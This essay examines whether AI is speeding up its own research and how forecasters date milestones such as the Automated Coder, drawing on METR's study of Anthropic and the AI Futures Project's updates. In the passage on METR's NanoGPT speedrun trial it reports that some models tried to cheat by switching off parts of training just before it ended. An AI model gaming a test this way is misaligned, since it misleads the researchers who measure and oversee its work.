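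Suppose that a 1% rise in A adds 0.5% to Ȧ through the first term and also raises C by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in C adds 0.6% to Ȧ. The total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. AI contributes 0.3 of that, but growth still slows down because the total is below 1. If the effect of capability on research doubled to 1.2, the total would be 1.1, and growth would speed up for as long as the elasticities held. A company whose AI has doubled the pace of its research could be in either position.

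In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helped them, they estimated that the actual gain had been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, research would become 4 times as productive at the 15% rate and 2.4 times as productive at the 9% rate. They call the calculation rough and think the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

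### Where the loop can stall

A large speed-up in coding produces a smaller speed-up in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* gives three reasons. Engineering is only part of the relevant labour, labour is only one input to algorithmic progress, and algorithmic progress is perhaps 60% to 80% of all progress.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes coding three times as fast and that coding takes up half of researchers' time. Their work as a whole then goes 1.5 times as fast. If the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, algorithmic progress becomes 1.22 times as fast, and if algorithms account for 70% of all progress, overall progress becomes 1.16 times as fast. Even instant coding would make overall progress only 1.29 times as fast. To get much further, AI has to help with the other half of the job, which includes deciding what to try and so requires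 research taste.

The need to run experiments can also limit researchers, however good their ideas are. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments.

A shortage of data could stall the loop in a way that matters more for general AI. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimising AI while its skill at other work lagged, for instance because nobody had recorded enough examples of that work. Patel's biologist, whose laboratory prepares slides in its own way, would benefit little unless the acceleration also produced a model that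 needs fewer examples.

The fourth obstacle is that some results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is easy, such as in making trained models cheaper to run, and less in designing new network architectures. This could produce only a short spurt of growth. Suppose that training has two necessary parts, each using 1 unit of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second part's compute 10-fold reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold saving. Cutting it 100-fold raises the saving to 1.98-fold, and no further improvement can take it past 2-fold. A method for learning on the job is likely to be hard to check, since researchers may have to watch a model work for weeks to see whether the method helped.

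### When thinking and compute are complements

Economists have a standard formula for production that needs two inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour, all set to 1 today. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and Y approaches a ceiling if one input grows while the other stays fixed.

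Epoch AI had taken a value from a study of American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. With compute fixed and unlimited labour, the formula becomes 0.5^(1/−0.4) = 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. On this estimate, an endless supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than sixfold. The result changes a great deal with ρ:

| Cognitive labour, with compute fixed | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
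|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times today's | 4.9 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The three columns are close together at ten times today's labour, because the ceilings matter only later. Early results from AI companies will therefore hardly help to tell them apart.

Forethought doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. The studies behind them usually cover about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an acceleration would involve changes of many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AIs doing research would become smarter as well as more numerous. Eight AI researchers in one survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, that improvement alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7.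 Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

Forethought also argues that experiments close in size to the largest training runs have become rarer over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This argument is less persuasive because total computing power grew quickly over the same years, and the objection is about what happens when computing power stops growing.

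Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware, which would be enough to reach general AI in the running example.

The same formula can describe two abilities instead of labour and compute. If K is research taste, L is coding, both have equal weight, and ρ is −0.4, then unlimited coding with no improvement in taste speeds up research about sixfold at most. The equal weights are arbitrary, but the example shows how a bottleneck ability can limit the loop even if AI is superhuman at everything else.

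### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop is already running is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to the end of October, METR's staff reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

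thezvi quotes the measurement behind this conclusion. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and stressed that this number was very uncertain.

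The pace is therefore measured in index points, and the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check. The measurement doesn't show that Anthropic's models are getting better at learning a job, or at judging research, twice as fast as before. In the AI Futures Model, twice as many points a year means twice as many orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, so the 12-fold annual growth in the running example would become 144-fold. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so with compute still growing 4-fold a year, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold instead of 3-fold. Either Anthropic's methods improved that much, or a point on the index now takes less effective compute than it used to.

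The size of the acceleration also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports speedup factors of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

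Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the company's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity is different from the company's productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his model.

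Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help others speed up. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic complains that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

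METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute for training or experiments, or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and that it is not confident in its current view. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions on its own.

One detail in Anthropic's reporting suggests that a model can gain research skill without a similar gain on the index. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 index points ahead, about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi guesses that Anthropic left out some general skills because it wanted the model for internal work.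 If so, a company can strengthen the loop without making its models much better in general, which is the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is about what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed that METR measured (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

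All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

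| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

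The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods depend on one company's figures, so if those figures were misleading, all of those methods would be affected. If we used METR's estimate for all developers, which is 1.4 instead of 1.9, and kept the 80% share, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.3-fold.

The last row depends on runs that had a very low probability under the model. In the median run, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matched a median researcher's. Requiring the runs to also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moves the date later, because it implies slower growth since then.

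Lifland and colleagues also changed their model's inputs and structure to try to explain why it had been wrong. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The first of their leading explanations concerns AI coding near the level of an Automated Coder. thezvi thinks they changed their view in the right direction but went somewhat too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

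### Evidence from other companies and tests

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, in an interview reported by The News International, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October statement deserves more weight because it included measurements, though the company's position may have changed. Either way, two leading companies that both rely on AI for most of their coding reported very different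 effects on their overall pace.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, an agent would complete both about 20% of the time. Ease of checking can't fully explain the gap between the two success rates, since engineers can test whether serving code works. Using AI to do AI research also requires expensive compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

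Tests of judgement are less encouraging. In TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton introduced in August 2026, a model picks the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

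Those models were far better than earlier ones at mathematics and coding, but those gains had apparently not carried over to this kind of judgement. However, the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. The proposals are also about safety, and a model might be better at judging ideas for making AI more capable.

METR found a similar weakness with a different method. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the new set included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.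 These results count against the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI already has a median researcher's taste. However, METR did not run these tests on Anthropic's unreleased models, which produced much of the acceleration it measured.

METR has also compared AI and human researchers by cost. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which spending on a person starts to yield more improvement than spending the same amount on an AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026.

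The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, while the human effort on the project came to about $250,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, but the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The project's maintainer judged about 70% of the AI-generated ideas usable, but described most of them as parameter adjustments. Some models tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of training just before it ended.

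Speedrun results are easy to check, so the models' small gains had other causes, probably including a lack of good ideas. Two leading human participants told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so a better sense of which ideas to drop would have saved them a lot of time. But METR tested models that newer ones have since overtaken and had them work alone, whereas companies mostly have people and AI work together. The result is therefore compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic.

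### Measurements that would show the loop reaching other abilities

If research is now moving twice as fast and supplying whatever AI lacks, abilities outside coding and mathematics should also have started to improve faster, perhaps after a delay. Researchers could test Anthropic's models from March 2024 onwards on neglected abilities, such as learning an unfamiliar job, and see whether the trend bends upwards after October 2025 as the index does. If only the index bends, that would suggest a narrow acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data to compare benchmarks with real work because the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore know less about how Anthropic's models perform on ordinary work than they do about OpenAI's, although Anthropic's models provide the clearest evidence of acceleration.

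Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, and think it would be useful to know which kinds of algorithm benefit most. If AI's contributions were nearly all faster code and cheaper inference, the gains from using AI to improve AI would probably be limited. It would be much better evidence that this process can supply missing abilities if new learning methods made up a growing share of AI's contributions.

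A better test of research taste would use results instead of expert opinion. A company could ask models and staff to predict which of two proposed experiments will bring the larger improvement, then run both. It could also randomly assign comparable projects to researchers with and without AI, which would separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress. METR says such an experiment would be very informative but hard to organise. To look for effects outside AI companies, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have used public records to check whether discoveries are speeding up in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Adding fields such as biology, where results take months to confirm, would show whether any acceleration extends beyond work that a computer can check.

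Data efficiency may be the most useful number to track, because it is one of the two gaps that Kokotajlo takes seriously and companies can measure it directly. They would only need to record how much text each new training recipe needs to reach a fixed loss. If that amount has fallen sharply since AI began to do much of the research, that would be good evidence that the loop is closing a gap the critics consider fundamental. METR had access to Anthropic's figures on data efficiency, according to the list that thezvi quotes, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks. The public cannot tell from METR's report whether the amount of text needed has begun to fall sharply.

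## How the arrival date changes when the endpoint needs several abilities

Companies keep their figures on data efficiency and other neglected abilities private, so forecasters have to estimate a single arrival date from incomplete evidence about several abilities. Forecasters who agree on how fast each ability is improving can still reach dates that are years apart if they combine the evidence differently.

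### Three abilities and one date

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A general endpoint requires coding, research taste and learning on the job. AI is 3 units short of the required level in each, and the gaps close at different speeds:

| Ability | Units gained per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.5 | 2 |
| Research taste | 0.75 | 4 |
| Learning on the job | 0.4 | 7.5 |

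A forecaster who treats progress as one quantity would average the three rates, which gives 0.88 units a year, and expect the endpoint in 3 ÷ 0.88 = 3.4 years. By then coding will have gained 5.1 units, but learning on the job only 1.4. The forecast is right if the 2.1 surplus units of coding can make up for the units missing elsewhere. If they can't, learning on the job is a bottleneck ability, and the endpoint is 7.5 years away.

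Neither calculation lets one ability speed up another. Now let coding, once complete at year 2, double the pace of research on everything else. Learning on the job has 2.2 units left at that point and covers them at 0.8 a year, which takes 2.75 years, so the endpoint arrives after 4.75 years. More generally, if finished coding makes the remaining research s times as fast, the answer is 2 + 5.5/s years:

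| Speed-up from automated coding | Years to the endpoint |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| 1.29-fold | 6.3 |
| 2-fold | 4.75 |
| 4-fold | 3.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.6 |

The 1.29 is the earlier illustrative figure for the effect of instant coding on overall progress. At a speed-up of about 4, the formula gives the same 3.4 years as the average. So if no ability can substitute for another, averaging can still produce the right date, but only by luck.

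The arrival date also depends on which ability brings the speed-up. If research taste doubles the pace but coding does not, the pace doubles at year 4 and the endpoint arrives at 5.75 years. If faster research helps only with work that a computer can check, learning on the job may keep improving at its old pace, and the endpoint would then arrive at 7.5 years.

The same assumptions determine how much a forecaster should revise the arrival date after good news. If coding improves twice as fast as expected, at 3 units a year, the averaged forecast comes forward by about 15 months, from 3.4 years to 2.2. The forecast that requires all three abilities and has no feedback does not change. With the doubling from feedback, the endpoint comes forward by six months, to 4.25 years, because coding is complete after one year. Two people can therefore agree entirely about a coding result and still revise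 their dates very differently.

### Joint probabilities

The example so far treats the rates as known. A forecaster who is unsure about them might give each ability an even chance of arriving by some date, such as 2032. If the three are independent, the chance of having all of them by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all three arrive in time or none does, it is 50%. For cases in between, there is an exact formula if the uncertainties follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation ρ between each pair:

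chance of all three = 1/8 + (3/4π) × arcsin ρ

| Correlation between the abilities | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 39% |
| 1 | 50% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the joint chance is well short of 50%. For three independent abilities, it doesn't reach 50% until the date by which each is 79% likely. The joint chance falls as more abilities are required, and for ten independent abilities with a 50% chance each, it is about 0.1%.

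Uncertainty about when each ability arrives can push the endpoint's median date past that of the slowest ability. In the invented example without feedback, suppose each of the three abilities has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between half and twice its estimated time, with lognormal distributions. If the dates are independent, the chance of reaching the endpoint within 7.5 years, the slowest ability's estimated time, is 40%, and the median moves to 8.7 years. If they are perfectly correlated, the median stays at 7.5 years. The chance of reaching the endpoint by the averaged date of 3.4 years is only 4% if the dates are independent and 13% if they are perfectly correlated.

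The correlation in this calculation is between errors in the forecasts, not between benchmark scores across models. A collapse in investment would delay all three abilities, and cheaper chips would probably bring all three forward. But if learning on the job turns out to need a method nobody has thought of, only that ability would arrive later. A forecaster should therefore assume a high correlation if they think compute is the main obstacle, and a low one if they think the obstacle is a set of separate missing ideas.

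Forecasters sometimes make this kind of inference informally. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project learned of preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The AI Futures Project reports that he took this as evidence that human-level coding was closer too. The inference is sound if whatever made taste improve faster than expected also improves coding.

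### When separate forecasts give an earlier date

Tracking abilities separately can also make the forecast date earlier. If the endpoint requires only coding, it arrives in 2 years, but the average gives 3.4 years because it includes two slower abilities that the endpoint does not need. For the same reason, a forecast of the Automated Coder based on a broad capability index could be too late.

An endpoint that needs only coding and research taste is 4 years away, or 3 if research goes twice as fast once the coding ability arrives. Kokotajlo roughly treats AI research as this kind of endpoint, because he thinks companies may be able to automate it without a model that learns on the job. An endpoint that covers all cognitive work would still need that slow ability, unless companies can manage without it there too.

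A new method might also close a gap all at once. If the chance of finding one for learning on the job is constant, at an average rate of one every five years, there is a 55% chance that it arrives within 4 years, by which time research taste is complete. The median date for the general endpoint falls from 7.5 years to 4, and the mean to 5.1. If completing the coding ability also doubles the pace of the search, there is a 55% chance that all three abilities are complete by year 3, so the endpoint will probably arrive before the date in the averaged forecast.

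Past progress of 0.4 units a year gives little information about whether such a method is near. Future progress could also be slower than this if the trend depends on training data that is about to run out.

### From time horizons to uplift

Forecasters can avoid estimating each ability by tracking a measure that depends on all the abilities the endpoint needs. The AI Futures Project has tried this for the Automated Coder, first with METR's time horizons.

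Forecasters are extremely unsure which horizon the milestone requires. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to date a similar but stricter milestone, the superhuman coder. These AI agents would each complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and the company could run 30 times as many of them as it has research engineers using 5% of its compute. Lifland's median for the required horizon was 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. That interval spans about 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at 4.5 months each, his central estimate at the time.

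The arrival date also depends on whether the doublings speed up. Going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one hour to two, because a worker who can plan for a month already has most of the skills needed for two. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. METR points out that the parameter for this effect could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Model. Benchmark results so far can't determine the parameter's value. The AI Futures Project reported that, with Kokotajlo's December 2025 inputs, switching to a constant doubling time delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034.

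In the April 2026 revision, both new data and a changed judgement about the endpoint moved the forecast date. After METR updated its task set and new models stayed on the fast trend of the previous two years, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from 3 years to 1, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. That threefold reduction removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. In total, his median moved earlier by roughly a year and a half.

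By August the project was also using coding uplift and revenue as anchors, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the most weight to uplift.

The simple calculation described earlier, in which uplift grows from 2 to 20 and uplift minus one doubles every five months, uses Kokotajlo's inputs. That growth takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

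Kokotajlo had some evidence for each input, though it conflicted. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift at 4, up from 1.25 in the same kind of survey seven months earlier. That implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. The full AI Futures Model puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of 32. He lowered this to 20 because the model does not account for AI's ability to finish coding tasks by less efficient routes than people take.

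Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to the Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Automated Coder at an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |

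Disagreement about the endpoint changes the arrival date by months here, compared with years for time horizons. The difficulty is instead in measuring current uplift and how fast it is growing, which a company could in principle do with a controlled experiment.

The revenue anchor assumes that the leading AI company's revenue rises exponentially with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, which was about a year's progress at the time. The forecasters expected slower growth, of 5-fold to 7-fold a year. Revenue is easy to observe and depends on customers finding the whole product useful, so it should reflect some weaknesses that benchmarks miss. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, and nobody knows what revenue would mark the arrival of an Automated Coder.

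In the same update, the AI Futures Project replaced effective compute with the ECI as the default display on its website, partly because it had doubts about treating training compute as a single number. The model still ties the ECI to effective compute, so the change affects the display more than the forecast. All three anchors are used to locate the Automated Coder on that one scale. Their agreement is some evidence about where it lies, but not about whether two companies at that point would have the same abilities.

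### How tasks that cannot substitute affect uplift

METR's simpler model gives a reason to expect uplift minus one to grow exponentially. It assumes that AI does a share f of research tasks instantly, that people do the rest, and that doing more of one task never makes up for doing less of another. Work then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, by Amdahl's law. An uplift of 2 means that AI can do half of the tasks, and an uplift of 20 means that it can do 95%.

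With this formula, uplift minus one equals f/(1 − f), the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it cannot. In the model, this ratio is a power function of effective compute, so the ratio grows exponentially whenever effective compute does.

The two forecasts can therefore be compared, but only roughly, because METR's model covers all of AI research and Kokotajlo's figure covers only coding. For early 2026, METR assumes that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, from 5-fold growth in efficiency and 2.6-fold growth in compute. METR also guessed that raising the automated share from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. If growth stays at 13-fold, uplift minus one doubles every 5 months at the fast end of that range, which matches Kokotajlo's figure, and every 14 months at the slow end. At the slow end, 4.25 doublings take almost five years, which would put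 an uplift of 20 in mid-2031.

METR's median date for automating 99% of AI research was still 2032, although its model allows no substitution between tasks. When METR varied the inputs, the date moved past 2036 only when slow automation was combined with steeply diminishing returns. The dates stay this early because enough effective compute eventually automates every task in the model. Bottlenecks delay the forecast date by decades only if some necessary ability improves much more slowly than the others or stops improving, and the model has no input for that.

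Halstead raised this possibility in the August update, where he thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would be the bottleneck for the Automated Coder. By epistemics he seems to mean how well a model judges what is true, and alignment is how reliably it does what its developers intend. An engineer who cannot trust an agent's report that the code works has to check it. Halstead acknowledged that these weaknesses had already been holding uplift down, so the trend should partly account for them. But if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, and technical skill cannot make up for them, the trend could slow later.

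To put numbers on this, let checking take up 10% of an engineer's original working time, and let AI speed up only the other 90%. Start with a total uplift of 2, and let the speed-up of that 90%, minus one, double every five months:

| Months from now | Uplift by the simple extrapolation | Uplift if checking does not get faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 15 | 9 | 5.5 |
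| 20 | 17 | 7 |

The right-hand column never passes 10, so this company never reaches an uplift of 20. But after five months, the two columns differ by less than the error in any existing survey of engineers. Even a measure chosen because it responds to every necessary ability can miss the one that will matter most if that ability takes up little of the work today.

The August forecasts did not treat this as the most likely outcome. The medians for the Automated Coder had moved earlier twice in eight months:

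| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early or mid-2032 | None |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The project's posts differ slightly on Lifland's figure for December. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, while the earlier ones were unclear about this. Kokotajlo's median is earlier than the date from his uplift calculation because he also used the full model and compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. He judged that events were progressing at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put the arrival of the Automated Coder in mid-2027. After METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again.

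### Adding up the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic had earlier tried the more direct approach of estimating the missing abilities one by one. They began with the date at which AI would match the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of realistic research engineering tasks with automatic scoring. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each gap would take. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch filled in the same list:

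| Gap | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to roughly 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's estimate was about five months shorter for longer tasks, where both had the best trend data, but 37 months longer in total for everything else. The method's median date for the superhuman coder was 2028 with Lifland's inputs and 2032 with FutureSearch's, and most of the difference came from gaps whose sizes both had largely guessed.

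In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains FutureSearch's reasons and says the biggest disagreement is about work without feedback. If a software project takes people six months, he finds it hard to imagine that training an AI to do it would take researchers much less time, since producing examples or checking results may itself take six months. This is a reasonable argument for a longer gap, but it doesn't establish how long the gap should be. Schwarz also expected trouble with communication between agents, which neither team had listed as a separate gap.

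Forecasters who estimate each gap in isolation and then add them will count the same years more than once. In the invented example, where the abilities improve side by side, they would add 2, 4 and 7.5 years and get 13.5 instead of the correct 7.5. Lifland and Jurkovic avoid this by making each milestone include the ones before it, so that each gap is only the extra time. In the example, coding takes 2 years, research taste another 2 and learning on the job another 3.5, which add up to 7.5.

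Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed a positive correlation between the gaps. When a forecaster adds times together, positive correlation widens the range of possible totals but doesn't change the mean. Correlation brings the median date forward in the earlier calculation because the abilities there develop in parallel and the endpoint arrives only when the last one does.

A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that the method has a poor record, because people misjudge what a task requires and discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from general ability, although people did once think that an AI that could play chess could do everything else. The last row of the table is meant to allow for such surprises. Lifland's 80% interval for it was 1 to 30 months, which is long enough for an ordinary overlooked difficulty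 but not for an idea that takes the field twenty years to find.

### Choosing between the methods

Forecasters thus have three main ways to allow for a slow ability, and each would treat the invented example differently:

| Method | Years to the endpoint in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor on a measure of the endpoint | 7.5 if the measure already reflects the slowest ability, otherwise too early | The bottleneck may not affect the measure yet |
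| Forecast each ability | 7.5, or 4.75 with the doubling | The list may be incomplete, and some rates are guesses |
| Add a gap to a single-quantity forecast | 3.4 plus the gap | Little evidence about the gap's size |

Anchoring works best for endpoints close to work that AI already does. Uplift is a good guide to the Automated Coder because companies already use AI for coding and can observe where it fails. No comparable measure exists for work that AI has hardly begun to do.

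Forecasting each ability separately shows most clearly why people disagree, but it also requires an estimate of how much progress in one ability speeds up the others. Changes to that estimate have moved published dates by years. When the AI Futures Project replaced its original model in December 2025, the central date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's inputs. About two of those five years came from the new model's smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that milestone. The estimate fell partly because of an error in the old code, which in one example gave a 3.06-fold speed-up at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87.

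A gap parameter is easy to add to any forecast, and Halstead used a version of it in August. To allow for research steps that his model leaves out, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of requiring at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts. A minimum in months stays the same however fast AI improves, whereas a gap in effective compute takes less time to close when growth is faster. Two orders of magnitude take 1.9 years at 12-fold growth a year and 0.9 years at 144-fold. Months are the better unit if the missing ability requires long trials in real workplaces, and effective compute is better if it mostly requires larger training runs.

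A possible gap may raise the mean arrival time without changing the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to the running example's 4.6 years and a 40% chance to an extra ten-year gap. The median is still 4.6 years, but the mean rises to 8.6. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were 26 months apart. Lifland and colleagues report that their 90th percentiles were over 40 years apart, at April 2030 and October 2070.
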